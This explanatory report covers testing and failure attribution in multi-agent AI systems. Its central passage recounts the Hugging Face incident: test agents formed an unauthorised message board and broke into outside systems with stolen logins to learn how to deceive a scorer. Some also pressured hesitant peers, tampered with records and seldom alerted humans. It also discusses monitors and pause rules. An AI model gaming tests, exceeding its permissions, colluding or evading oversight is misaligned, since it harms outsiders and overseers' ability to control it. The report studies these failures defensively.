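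Testers should also reword the agents' instructions without changing their meaning. If a small change in wording produces very different behaviour, the original result is a poor guide to how the system will behave after its next update. For the same reason, testers should retest the whole system whenever it gets a new tool or model. In the vehicle experiment, the update would have passed a test of the depth component alone. Testing the detectors would have revealed the loss, and separate results for near and far objects would have helped explain it.

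### Fault injection

Rare failures take many runs to appear, so testers can cause faults deliberately. They might delay a message, disable a tool, change the environment unexpectedly or replace one agent with a faulty version. This shows whether the rest of the system detects the fault, limits the damage and recovers.

To measure the checker from the 20-step example, testers could insert a wrong figure into each of 100 correct results and count how many the checker finds. If it finds 80, the calculation at the start would predict a success rate of 82 per cent.

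The prediction may be too optimistic, however, because people tend to plant errors that they can recognise. An altered digit is easier to find than an outdated rule that both worker and checker learned in training. If half of the real errors come from such shared blind spots and the checker misses all of those, a checker that finds 80 per cent of planted errors may find only 40 per cent of real ones. Testers can reduce this gap by using real mistakes from earlier runs, with correct answers supplied by people or an independent source, but they can only use mistakes that someone has discovered.

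### Checks at the interfaces

A program can examine what passes from one component to the next instead of judging the whole result. *Maat* (2026) describes fixed checks of this kind for teams of language-model agents. The checks test whether a message contains all the required fields, whether names and other details stay the same across handovers, and whether the output meets the stated requirements. Other parts of the system monitor agents for malfunctions and can interrupt the run.

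Because these checks follow fixed rules, they do not share the language model's blind spots. In Shekkizhar and colleagues' study, an automatic comparison rejected a result because two sets of numbers differed by as much as 13.76. But a rule can test only what its author wrote down, so it may accept a distance that is in the right field and format but was measured from the wrong part of the vehicle. *Maat* also reports that its checks of whether agents stay within their roles have had limited testing.

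Checking every interface cannot replace testing the complete system. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) points out that accidents can result from interactions even when every component works as designed. In the retail example, each $9,999 order is a valid message, so a program would have to compare many orders to detect the pattern.

### Measuring more than the final result

A test of the complete system can also miss failures if it scores only the outcome. In one of Shekkizhar and colleagues' scenarios, a vendor and a client negotiated compensation for a breach of a service agreement. Both filed the same settlement of $24,000, which passed all ten checks of the outcome. But the vendor's agent had disclosed confidential information about the cause of the breach, and scored only 4 out of 10 for its conduct.

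Scores for the final document can also hide a lack of cooperation. On some tasks, replacing the lead agent changed the score considerably, while replacing the specialists produced about as many gains as losses. The score counted how many requirements the document met, and a lead agent could meet many of them with its own files. A test of cooperation must include some requirements that depend on information only another agent has, and the instructions must not reveal which agent has it. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that agents contacted their peers mainly when the task named the missing documents.

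Testers need to see the agents' messages and tool calls as well as the final result. Long runs produce too much text for people to read in full, so many testers use a language model as a judge. The Gradient Institute advises comparing the judge's labels with people's labels on a representative sample from the same system. Agents' explanations of their own actions are less reliable evidence, because the reason an agent gives can differ from the process that produced the action. If an agent writes that it checked a source, testers can use the log of tool calls to see whether it opened the source.

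## How components can cause harm together

A joint harm is one that no component's action would have produced alone. The lost discounts in the Gradient Institute's example are a joint harm, because the two retail agents split orders only in reaction to each other. But if one agent deletes a customer database, the harm has a single source, even if many other agents worked on the project.

Components can cause harm together even if no single component was necessary for it. Suppose a hundred agents send requests to a website and sixty would have been enough to crash it. No agent could have crashed the site alone, but removing any one of them would not have prevented the crash.

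### Accident, spread and coordination

Joint harms arise in three main ways, which can overlap:

- Accidental combination: actions that are harmless separately add up to harm. One hospital agent might approve a blood thinner and another a painkiller. Each drug is safe for the patient by itself, but together they cause bleeding. Chains of small errors also belong here.
- Spread of a bad goal: one component adopts a harmful goal and others take it over. For example, a customer-service agent might discover that its score rises when it closes complaints without answering them, and write this tip in the team's shared notes. One agent that did this would annoy a few customers, but a whole team would leave the company with no working complaints service.
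- Unauthorised coordination: components work together in a way that nobody approved. A company might ask two agents to check the same accounts separately. If the agents find a way to compare notes and settle on one answer, the company gets two matching reports and wrongly believes that it has two independent checks.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published its account on 26 August in a blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and a longer technical report. On the same day, two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research published their own findings. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is mainly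 about how the agents worked together.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a secret text called a flag. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in parallel and meant each to work alone. Some tasks could not be solved in the intended way (30 to 40 per cent, according to ExploitGym's developers). About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

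On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task left a request for ideas where other agents could read it. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised board, and about 700 had joined the attack.

The agents on the board were mostly stuck on their tasks. According to OpenAI, its models had never solved 198 (22 per cent) of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

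### How roles and information spread

About ten hours after the first message, an agent arrived that had the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget. The founder gave it a file of notes, and the newcomer began to act as an orchestrator, although nobody had appointed it. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about 10 per cent of all assignments on the board while it was active. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to this orchestrator.

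Some agents looked for others with little budget left and persuaded them to run experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' own tasks. The results helped the group learn things that a lone agent could not, such as what happened after an agent submitted its answer and stopped running. When one recruit hesitated to give up its remaining budget, another agent reminded it of its promise and argued that the result would save hundreds of others. The recruit decided to go ahead.

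The agents also developed working rules. They used "HOLD" to ask others to wait and "VETO" to block a proposal, and each shared resource could have an owner. New habits spread by imitation. One agent set up a mailbox for messages addressed to it, but nobody used it. Five hours later, another agent apparently had the same idea independently, and others copied it. The rules did not always work. In one case, an agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal, got no reply and went ahead.

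The attack grew out of the board's existing projects. On 10 July, an agent posted working login details for Hugging Face accounts, and the next morning agents gained their first access to the company's internal data. Hundreds of agents then stopped their other work to join the attack. Wijk and colleagues followed 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and found that the share taking part rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent within the day.

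New coordinators took over and assigned agents to different parts of the attack, while the agent that had organised much of the earlier work played only a minor role. Early on 12 July, many agents stopped running at the same time, including all eleven that Wijk and colleagues identified as the main coordinators. Activity then fell sharply. The researchers do not know why the agents stopped.

### Agents that declined or objected

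Some agents refused to take part. OpenAI describes agents that read the board, judged the activity unethical and left. It also describes a few that took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data. Wijk and colleagues found an agent that recognised the attack as malicious and avoided it. Another refused to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines but kept using its stolen access.

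In one exchange, an agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset from someone else's account to ask for access. It asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the email because it would manipulate a real person, and the first agent obeyed. The second agent appears to be the one that had posted the Hugging Face login details, so it objected to this tactic but not to the attack as a whole.

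An agent could also drop its objections under pressure from other agents. OpenAI describes an agent that paused because its task did not permit harm to outside systems. Another agent then wrote "GO" and set a deadline of six minutes. The first agent treated this as authorisation and continued, although OpenAI had not authorised either agent to act.

Neither account includes a count of the agents that refused. Wijk and colleagues conclude that ethical concerns rarely changed what agents did. They searched about 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, and none of those agents did. Some agents wrote that reporting was not their task or that they had no way to report. Others posted their concerns on the message board, which the attackers also used.

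### The motive for the attack

In early coverage of the attack, Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents were looking in Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test. OpenAI's technical report also says that they tried to cheat by finding solutions online.

Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that most of the agents wanted to find out how an automated scorer worked so that they could deceive it. By the time of the attack, the agents already had a general way to work out the flag for any task. They had also read the research paper on ExploitGym, and believed that the scorer would check their transcripts and reject a flag obtained without the intended flaw.

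In fact, OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check. The agents could have submitted the flags they had, so attacking Hugging Face could not have improved their scores. OpenAI's blog post describes the same mistaken belief, so its two accounts differ in emphasis.

Wijk and colleagues looked for motives in the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several.

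| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

For around 60 per cent, the main motive was to understand the scorer, and for roughly 30 per cent it was to find solutions or records. These two motives are hard to separate, because an agent might want a record of an earlier attempt either to copy the solution or to see how the scorer judged it. A language model assigned the labels, and the researchers did not have time to check them in detail.

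The accounts also differ about who did what. Wijk and colleagues report that the agent that posted login details on 10 July had found two working sets, while OpenAI counts fourteen. OpenAI's technical report attributes the main chain of intrusion to "an instance" of the research model, whereas Wijk and colleagues say different agents took the decisive steps. This affects whether the attack was a joint harm in the strict sense, since a single agent might have managed part of it alone. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached by itself, but they did not test this experimentally.

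Their investigation had other limits. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI. The company set the period they could study and could remove non-public information from their report. The transcripts were too long to read in full, so the researchers relied heavily on analyst agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They warn that these analysts made mistakes, tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they studied, and may have made the group look better coordinated than it was. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained entries that the agents had falsified, though all those the researchers found were small tests. Greenblatt's (2026) summary for Redwood, published under the same title, covers the same investigation, so it is not independent confirmation.

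### Mechanisms in teams with a common task

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides failures among AI agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Conflict mostly concerns agents with different goals. Components with a common task can fail through miscoordination, when their actions do not fit together, or through collusion, when they cooperate in ways people do not want. Both occurred in July, since the agents also overwrote one another's work and ignored requests to pause.

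Hammond and colleagues also list seven factors that raise the risk. Five of them help explain the spread of harm in a team with a common task:

- Network effects: connections let behaviour spread, so a discovery by one agent can change what hundreds do.
- Selection pressures: training strengthens whatever earned a reward, including behaviour that nobody intended.
- Destabilising dynamics: agents react to one another in a loop. Each agent that joins an attack makes it look more promising to the next.
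- Emergent agency: the group acquires abilities or goals that its members lack separately.
- Multi-agent security: combining systems creates new weaknesses. If one agent obtains a password and shares it, limits on the other agents' access no longer work.

OpenAI's investigation offers some evidence of selection pressure. OpenAI trains its models to cooperate through an approved tool and believes that agents generalised from this to improvised channels. In one training run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but the rate of serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. Agents have to learn which channels and partners they may use. Designers cannot simply discourage all cooperation, because a team with a common task depends on it.

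Emergent agency is harder to establish. In an interview in *Q&A* (Franklin and Rachman, 2026), Christian List says that any agent, including a group, must represent its environment, have goals, and be able to act on its environment in pursuit of them. A crowd walking through a square does not meet these conditions. The message board comes closer, because it held a shared record of what agents had learned, and large groups of them pursued common projects. However, the agents disagreed about tactics and often worked against one another, so it is doubtful that the board as a whole had goals of its own, rather than just containing many agents with similar goals.

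### Why separate tests miss joint harm

As with the retail agents, testing each hospital agent separately would reveal no problem, because the harm occurs only when both agents are involved. Harmful work can also be split into parts that each look harmless.

The risk also depends on the number of agents. Suppose one agent in 1,000 would start an unauthorised message board unprompted. Testing 100 agents separately would miss this behaviour about 90 per cent of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰). A run of 10,000 agents would contain about ten such agents, and one would be enough if the others joined whatever board they found. Separate tests would also not show whether the others would join, because an agent working alone never finds a board to join.

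For the same reason, greatly reducing the risk from each agent may not be enough. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its normal product software and instructions could reduce a model's tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. If such a measure cut the rate in the example to one in 100,000, there would still be about a 10 per cent chance that at least one agent in a run of 10,000 would misbehave.

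A group can also develop preferences that its members do not show individually. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli put language-model agents in groups of 24 to 200. In each round, two agents chose a name from the same list and earned a reward if their choices matched. Each agent remembered only its own recent rounds, yet each group settled on a shared name. The groups could consistently favour certain names even when agents tested separately showed no preference. The same process could make a harmful habit standard in a team.

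The people responsible for OpenAI's systems also each saw only part of the problem. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. In late May, an internal team observed an agent using an earlier message board. On 27 June, an alert led staff to agents using such a board in an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that the run did not have to stop. In early July, staff responding to an outage repaired the affected server and erased the board as a side effect. According to OpenAI, the leaders of that response did not know what the messages meant. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were exchanging messages again the next day.

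### How division can add safety

Dividing work can also prevent harm. A single agent that reads emails, chooses suppliers and pays invoices can lose a company's money through one mistake. The company can instead give each component only the access it needs. One agent reads the emails and proposes payments, another checks each proposal against the contract, and only a separate payment program can transfer money.

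Suppose deceptive emails lead the first agent to propose a fraudulent payment in 2 per cent of cases, and the checker misses 10 per cent of fraudulent proposals. If their errors are independent, fraud succeeds in 0.2 per cent of cases. If the checker instead relies on the same deceptive emails and misses half of the fraudulent proposals, fraud succeeds in 1 per cent of cases, so dividing the work still helps, but much less.

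This protection needs four conditions:

- Software outside the agents' control must enforce the permissions. An instruction not to make payments is weaker than having no access to the payment system.
- The components must have no way around the separation. OpenAI's agents ran in separate environments but could all reach a common supporting service. OpenAI now recommends several overlapping controls that work independently, so that a failure in one does not open the whole system.
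- The reviewer needs evidence that the worker cannot alter. At least 20 per cent of the agents in the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues studied showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their actions.
- The reviewer must be able to stop an action, and silence must count as a refusal. The 40-second veto failed because the agent treated silence as consent.

The reviewer also needs a different role from the workers, as the vetoes on the message board show. The agent that blocked the email to the dataset's owner was reviewing a detail of a project its peers had already accepted, while a reviewer who answers to the company can reject the project itself.

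OpenAI already offers a more independent review in Codex, its programming product. Before an agent takes an action that needs special permission, a second model examines it and either blocks it or asks the user. OpenAI did not use this reviewer in the ExploitGym test. In preliminary experiments on records from the incident, OpenAI found that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run examined. This is encouraging, but the agents in those records were not trying to get past this reviewer. A live test would be needed to show whether agents would find another route after being blocked.

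Reviewers also need a rule for when they can't tell whether a group of agents is doing something harmful. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects its staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule will sometimes interrupt harmless work, and it protects outsiders only if the alert comes early enough. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, but it improved that monitoring after studying the incident, so a new kind of attack may trigger less warning.

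## Finding the component that caused a result

Pausing a harmful run limits the damage, but engineers still have to find which component needs repair. Logs are often too long to read in full, as Wijk and colleagues found with the Hugging Face transcripts, and a failure may become visible long after the step that led to it. Engineers also need to define what it means for one component to cause a result that several produced together.

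### Replacing one action

The usual definition of a failure's cause relies on an intervention. An engineer takes a failed run, keeps everything before a certain step, replaces the action at that step with a correct one and lets the system continue. If the task now succeeds, the original action caused the failure.

Suppose a team has to report a company's revenue. At step 3, a worker reads 2.1 billion dollars in a filing but writes down 1.2 billion. At step 4, another worker misspells a heading. Correcting the heading leaves the revenue wrong, but correcting the figure fixes it, so the copying error caused the failure.

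Agents' outputs vary by chance, so a single successful rerun with a correction is weak evidence that the correction helped. Repeated reruns with and without the correction give stronger evidence. If the system succeeds in 2 of 10 reruns without the correction and in 9 of 10 with it, the correction made a large difference.

### Removing a component and the Shapley value

Interventions can also measure what a component contributes across many tasks. Working this out for every component is called credit assignment. The simplest method is to remove one component and see how much the score falls.

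Suppose a retriever finds documents, a solver writes answers and a checker corrects them. Engineers test every combination on 100 questions. The solver alone answers 40 correctly, the retriever and solver 70, the solver and checker 50, and all three together 90. Every combination without the solver scores 0, because no other component writes answers.

Removing the retriever lowers the score from 90 to 50, so its credit is 40. The solver's credit is 90 and the checker's is 20. These credits add up to 150, although the team answered only 90 questions correctly. Removal counts some answers more than once, because an answer that needs both the retriever and the solver is lost when either one is removed.

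The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, avoids this double counting. It starts with no components and adds them one at a time. Each component's credit is the rise in the score when it joins, averaged over all possible orders:

| Order of joining | Retriever | Solver | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| R, S, C | 0 | 70 | 20 |
| R, C, S | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| S, R, C | 30 | 40 | 20 |
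| S, C, R | 40 | 40 | 10 |
| C, R, S | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| C, S, R | 40 | 50 | 0 |
| Average | 18.3 | 63.3 | 8.3 |

The rises in each row add up to 90, so the averages do too, apart from rounding. In general, if v(T) is the score of a set of components T and there are n components in total, the Shapley value of component i is

φ_i = Σ_T [|T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n!] · (v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T)),

where the sum covers every set T that does not contain i. The fraction in square brackets is the share of orders in which exactly the members of T join before i. For the retriever, only two sets matter. It adds 30 to the solver alone, which has a weight of 1/6, and 40 to the solver and checker, which have a weight of 1/3. This gives 5 + 13.3 = 18.3.

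The two methods differ even more when components can replace one another. In the earlier example of a hundred agents that crash a website when sixty would have been enough, removing any one agent changes nothing, so each gets a credit of zero. The Shapley value treats all the agents alike and gives each 1 per cent of the credit for the crash.

Which number to use depends on the purpose. An engineer deciding whether to keep paying for the checker should use 20, because removing it while keeping the retriever and solver would lose 20 correct answers. The checker's Shapley value of 8.3 also takes into account combinations of components that nobody intends to run. It is more useful for dividing a fixed amount, such as a payment, among the components' suppliers.

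The Shapley value also requires many tests. Three components form 8 combinations, counting the empty one, but twenty form 1,048,576. Engineers can estimate the value by sampling random orders in which to add the components. They also have to decide what replaces a missing component, since replacing a checker with one that approves everything would give different scores from replacing it with one that rejects everything.

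### Using credit in joint training

When several components learn together, the simplest training method gives them all the same reward for the final result. A checker that did nothing then gets as much reward as the solver that found the answer, and training reinforces what both did. Moonshot avoided this problem by keeping Kimi K2.5's workers fixed while the orchestrator learned.

Another solution is a difference reward, which applies the removal method to a single attempt. If G is the team's score, a is the set of all the components' actions, a_−i is the same set without component i's action, and d_i is a default action for that component, its reward is

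D_i = G(a) − G(a_−i, d_i).

Suppose the checker approves the solver's answer by default, and the team scores 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The checker's reward is 1 − 0 = 1 if it repairs a wrong answer, 0 if it approves a correct one, and −1 if it spoils a correct one. The second term, the team's score under the default, doesn't depend on what the checker did. So as long as the others' actions stay the same, anything the checker does to raise its own reward raises the team's score by the same amount.

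Some training methods replace the fixed default with the team's average score over the actions the component might have taken, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the solver chooses a quick method with probability 0.75 and a careful one with probability 0.25, and the team would score 60 with the first and 80 with the second. The average is 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 80 = 65. The careful method gets a credit of 80 − 65 = +15 and the quick one gets 60 − 65 = −5, so training makes the careful method more likely. Running every alternative would take too long, so a second learned model usually estimates the scores, and errors in its estimates lead to errors in the credit.

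Training can also use Shapley values as rewards. They divide the team's entire score among its components, but calculating them requires estimating the scores of many smaller teams that never run. An action that would help these smaller teams can raise a component's Shapley value even if it makes the full team worse.

### The decisive error

Averages over many tasks don't identify the action that spoiled a particular run. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, turned this search into a task for language models, which they call automated failure attribution. Let τ be a run, and let Z(τ) be 1 if it failed and 0 if it succeeded. Let τ^(i,t) be the run that results from correcting agent i's action at step t. The action is a decisive error if

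Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ^(i,t)) = 0.

A run can contain several decisive errors, and Zhang and colleagues count the earliest as the cause. *RECAST* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets three conditions for the test: everything before step t stays fixed, the corrected action must be feasible, and the system runs again from step t.

The replacement must be feasible, meaning something the agent could have done with the information it had. If any text were allowed, an engineer could put the complete answer into the orchestrator's first message, and almost every failure would count as beginning at step 1.

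Even with this condition, the rule can give a debatable answer. Suppose the revenue example includes a checker that must compare every figure with the filing, and it approves the wrong figure at step 5. Correcting either the worker's action at step 3 or the checker's action at step 5 would have saved the report, so both are decisive errors. Only the worker gets the blame, because its mistake came first. But the designers may have added the checker because workers sometimes copy figures wrongly, and repairing the checker might prevent many other failures too.

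Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the opposite rule for such cases in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*. If a later component has the explicit task of catching a mistake and misses it, they blame the step where it was missed, because the system could still have recovered until then. *AgentRx* (2026) similarly looks through 170 failed runs for the first critical failure from which each run could not recover. A method that finds the right step under Zhang and colleagues' rule could therefore be wrong about the same run under one of the other two.

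It can also be unclear whether an orchestrator or a worker caused a failure. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) describes a search for a place within a five-minute walk. The orchestrator dealt with the constraints at step 14, the web-browsing agent overlooked them at step 16, and the failure appeared at step 19. The orchestrator may have left something out of its instructions, or the web-browsing agent may have missed something in them.

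Wang and colleagues propose a test for a related case, in which a team keeps repeating a failed step. The orchestrator is responsible if it repeats the same command despite the error messages, and the worker is responsible if it still fails when the orchestrator tries a different approach each time. They also assign no blame for a mistake that the team later corrects.

### The first test of language models

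Zhang and colleagues built a dataset called Who&When to test how well language models can locate decisive errors. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems. A program generated most of these systems, and people designed one by hand, a team of agents called Magentic-One. Experts labelled the agent and step responsible for each failure, which took them more than 84 hours in total.

The researchers tested three ways of using a language model as a judge to identify the cause from the log. In the first, the judge reads the whole log at once. In the second, it reads one step at a time and stops when it finds the error. In the third, it repeatedly decides which half of the remaining log contains the error.

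Judges that read the whole log were best at naming the agent, with 53.5 per cent accuracy, and judges that read one step at a time were best at naming the step, with 14.2 per cent.

Random guessing would have found the right step in about 19 per cent of the runs from generated systems, because those runs are short. A guess has a 20 per cent chance of being right in a run of five steps, but only a 2 per cent chance in a run of fifty. The runs from the hand-built system are much longer. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) cites step accuracies of 25.5 and 8.8 per cent for the two parts of the dataset.

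### Better models and better maps of the run

Newer methods are considerably more accurate. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, August 2026) describes a method in which one agent first turns the log into a graph, instead of giving it to the judge as one long text. Each node covers one or more steps and summarises what the agent received and produced. An arrow connects two nodes if the later one reused earlier work in a way that relates to the failure. A second agent then follows the arrows backwards and checks the original log before it moves the blame to an earlier step.

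| Claude Opus 5 as judge | Generated: agent | Generated: step | Hand-built: agent | Hand-built: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 67.2% | 46.4% | 50.0% | 22.4% |
| With the graph | 71.2% | 55.2% | 63.8% | 29.3% |

Most of the progress on generated systems seems to come from better models. Reading the whole log, Claude Opus 5 found the right step in 46.4 per cent of runs, compared with 25.5 per cent in 2025, and the graph added 8.8 percentage points. The format of the log matters more for some other models. When Bakish and colleagues grouped consecutive steps by the same agent, Claude Sonnet 4's step accuracy rose from 20.6 to 48.4 per cent.

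There is less progress on the hand-built system. With only 58 runs, the graph's gain in step accuracy amounts to four more correct answers, 17 (29.3 per cent) instead of 13. An earlier method, A2P, had already reached 29.3 per cent with GPT-4o, a much older model. Wang and colleagues' method also reached it with DeepSeek-V3.2, but when Bakish and colleagues ran its published code with Claude Opus 5, it found the right step in only 19.0 per cent of runs.

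Deng, Zheng and colleagues reported in *Defa* (October 2026) that, using the model GLM-5.2, they identified the responsible agent in 72.3 per cent of all 184 runs and the responsible step in 52.7 per cent. Combining Bakish and colleagues' results in the same way gives about 69 and 47 per cent. The two groups used different models, so these figures can't show which method is better.

Deng and colleagues' method also traces how information passes from step to step. In one of their examples, a team has to count the films that appear in two top-ten lists. A web-browsing agent retrieves a table at step 12, an assistant compares the lists at step 16, and the answer, five, appears at step 19. The correct answer is six. The table shows *Demon Slayer* in tenth place, but the assistant left it out and counted the film below it instead. Step 16 is therefore the decisive error, because the retrieval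 at step 12 was correct and the answer at step 19 only repeated the assistant's mistake.

An attribution can be useful even if it isn't exact. Deng and colleagues gave their method's diagnoses to a program that turns lessons from past runs into written instructions for agents. Accuracy on later tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with the program's usual feedback. *AgenTracer* reports gains of 4.8 to 14.2 per cent when existing teams received feedback from a small model trained to trace failures. These gains show that the feedback helped, but not that it always identified the right step.

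### Planted errors

Who&When has few runs and, as *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) points out, little variety in its agents and tasks. Labelling thousands more runs by hand would take too long, so several research groups plant errors instead. They pick a step, instruct the agent to make a certain kind of mistake there, and let the run continue. They then know the cause without an expert having to read the log.

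*Who&When Pro* applies this method to 12,326 runs with text, images and video. It replays the beginning of a successful run exactly, then introduces an error. Because the original run succeeded, there is good evidence that the introduced error caused the failure.

Judges do much better on these runs. Deng and colleagues' method found the right step in 80.3 per cent of 300 text runs from Who&When Pro, compared with 52.7 per cent on the original dataset. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) excludes the single-agent runs from its tests because methods already solve nearly all of them.

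These high scores may not show that judges can find ordinary errors. A judge often has to compare steps to recognise a real mistake. In one run, for example, an agent declares a book ready to put away, but an earlier step records that the agent has not found it. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) tested whether a program could find planted errors without comparing steps.

The program gives each word a weight, scores every step separately and picks the highest-scoring one. It examined runs from ALFAgent and smolagents, the only two of the eight text systems in Who&When Pro that record the agents' reasoning. It found the planted error in all 311 ALFAgent runs, while GPT-4.1, which could read the whole log, found 58.8 per cent. From the reasoning alone, the program found 95.2 per cent of the errors in 3,276 smolagents runs. The words with the largest weights in ALFAgent included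 "already", "so" and "now".

The ALFAgent runs also contained a simpler clue to the planted error's location. The agent recorded no reasoning after the error, so the error was at the last step with reasoning in 310 of the 311 runs. A rule that always chose this step would be right 99.7 per cent of the time without analysing the text.

Xu and Gao trained two small language models on these labels, and both found at least 99.7 per cent of the errors. When the researchers added plausible reasoning to the steps after the error, the smaller model's score fell by 98 to 99 points and the larger one's by 31 to 36. The errors had not changed, so the models had mostly learned to spot where the reasoning stopped. The scores of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had no such training, fell by only 4 and 9 points.

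These results may occur because planting the mistakes leaves traces in an agent's wording, or because the mistakes are so obvious that a careful reader could recognise them from one step. Xu and Gao's tests cannot distinguish between these explanations. In either case, a high score on these runs is weak evidence that a judge can find a mistake that looks reasonable by itself.

Another dataset, AFTraj, allows a comparison between planted and natural errors. A program that read only the current turn of a conversation and GPT-4.1 each found 82 of its 163 errors, but not the same ones:

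| Judge | 108 planted errors | 55 natural errors | All 163 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that reads one turn | 65.7% | 20.0% | 50.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.1% | 54.5% | 50.3% |

The tie depends entirely on the dataset's mix of errors, and GPT-4.1 would have won clearly if more of them had been natural. But part of the difference may come from the type of task, because all the programming failures in AFTraj were planted.

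The choice of score also affects how much better a judge looks than a simple rule. In a third dataset, Aegis, the judge has to name every faulty agent in a conversation. On a measure that gives partial credit, GPT-4.1 scored 50.0 per cent and a rule that blamed every agent scored 49.2 per cent. When only a completely correct set counted, GPT-4.1 scored 20.7 per cent and the rule scored 1.5 per cent.

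### What the log leaves out

The logs in Who&When contain what each agent wrote but not everything it read. If an agent gives a wrong date, the log may not show whether the agent misread a document or received the wrong one. Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21 per cent of the 184 failures, developers could not reliably find the cause from these logs. Some of the judges' errors may therefore result from missing information rather than poor reasoning.

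Chen and colleagues' dataset, TraceElephant, contains 220 failures from three systems. It records the agents' inputs, messages, tool calls and settings as well as their outputs. With outputs alone, a judge that could search the log named the right agent in 54 per cent of cases and the right step in 17 per cent. With the full record, it named the right agent in 66 per cent and the right step in 30 per cent. In both tests the judge also had the correct answer to the task. When it had the full record but not the answer, accuracy fell to 59 per cent for agents and 26 per cent for steps.

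TraceElephant also includes the software needed to run each system again. When judges could test a candidate step by changing it and rerunning the system, step accuracy rose from 30.3 to 33.3 per cent. The gain is small, although this method comes closest to the definition of a decisive error. The judges tested only steps they had already picked out, so a rerun could rule out a wrong candidate but could not find a cause the judge had missed.

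Fuller records help designers as well as researchers. A company that wants to diagnose failures has to save each agent's inputs during the run, because it may not be able to reconstruct them afterwards.

### Labels at the end of a run

A judge can also score well by guessing the part of a run where the label usually falls. Naagarajan and Streif studied this in October 2026 with agents that handled requests from simulated airline and shop customers. Always choosing the last step, without reading the log, matched the labels 67 to 96 per cent of the time.

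The rule did so well because of how the labels were produced. Success in these tasks depends on the final state of a database, such as whether the right booking has changed. A program labels as decisive the agent's first change after which the correct actions can no longer produce the intended state. For example, the agent might cancel a ticket that nobody can restore.

Most of the agents that failed made no such change, but gave up or handed the customer to a person while the task was still possible. These runs had no decisive step, so the researchers labelled the point where the agent gave up, which is nearly always at the end of the run. Only 66 of 596 failures, or 11.1 per cent, had a decisive step that the program could confirm. On those 66, the last-step rule did little better than chance.

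Naagarajan and Streif therefore recommend reporting how far a method exceeds the best rule that looks only at position. If Acc(f) is the accuracy of method f and A_pos is the accuracy of that rule, the gain is

L = Acc(f) − A_pos.

A method's gain is its accuracy minus that of the best position rule, such as always naming the last step. A method with 80 per cent accuracy gains only 5 points if the best rule reaches 75 per cent, while a method with 30 per cent accuracy gains 22 points if the best rule reaches 8 per cent. None of the methods tested gained anything on runs in which the agent gave up, but several published methods kept a clear advantage on other datasets.

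The position of the labelled step does not explain all success at failure attribution, so each dataset needs its own comparison with a rule based on position. In the runs from ALFAgent, a rule that chose between the last two steps was right in only 2 of 311 cases. But in video runs from Who&When Pro, Xu and Gao found that always naming the final step scored 63.3 per cent, compared with 59.8 per cent for GPT-4.1.

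### Whether a single cause exists

All these accuracy figures are calculated on the assumption that each failure has one correct answer. Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* by having three experts separately label 289 failed runs. The experts could mark as many steps as they liked and had to explain each choice. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked only 16.2 per cent, two marked 27.8 per cent, and just one marked 56.1 per cent.

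Experts can have good reasons to disagree about which step contains the first mistake. One may think that an agent should have searched the web first, while another accepts its decision to write a program and finds the first mistake at a different step. According to In and colleagues, several answers can be valid, and language models seemed bad at failure attribution mainly because earlier tests accepted only one.

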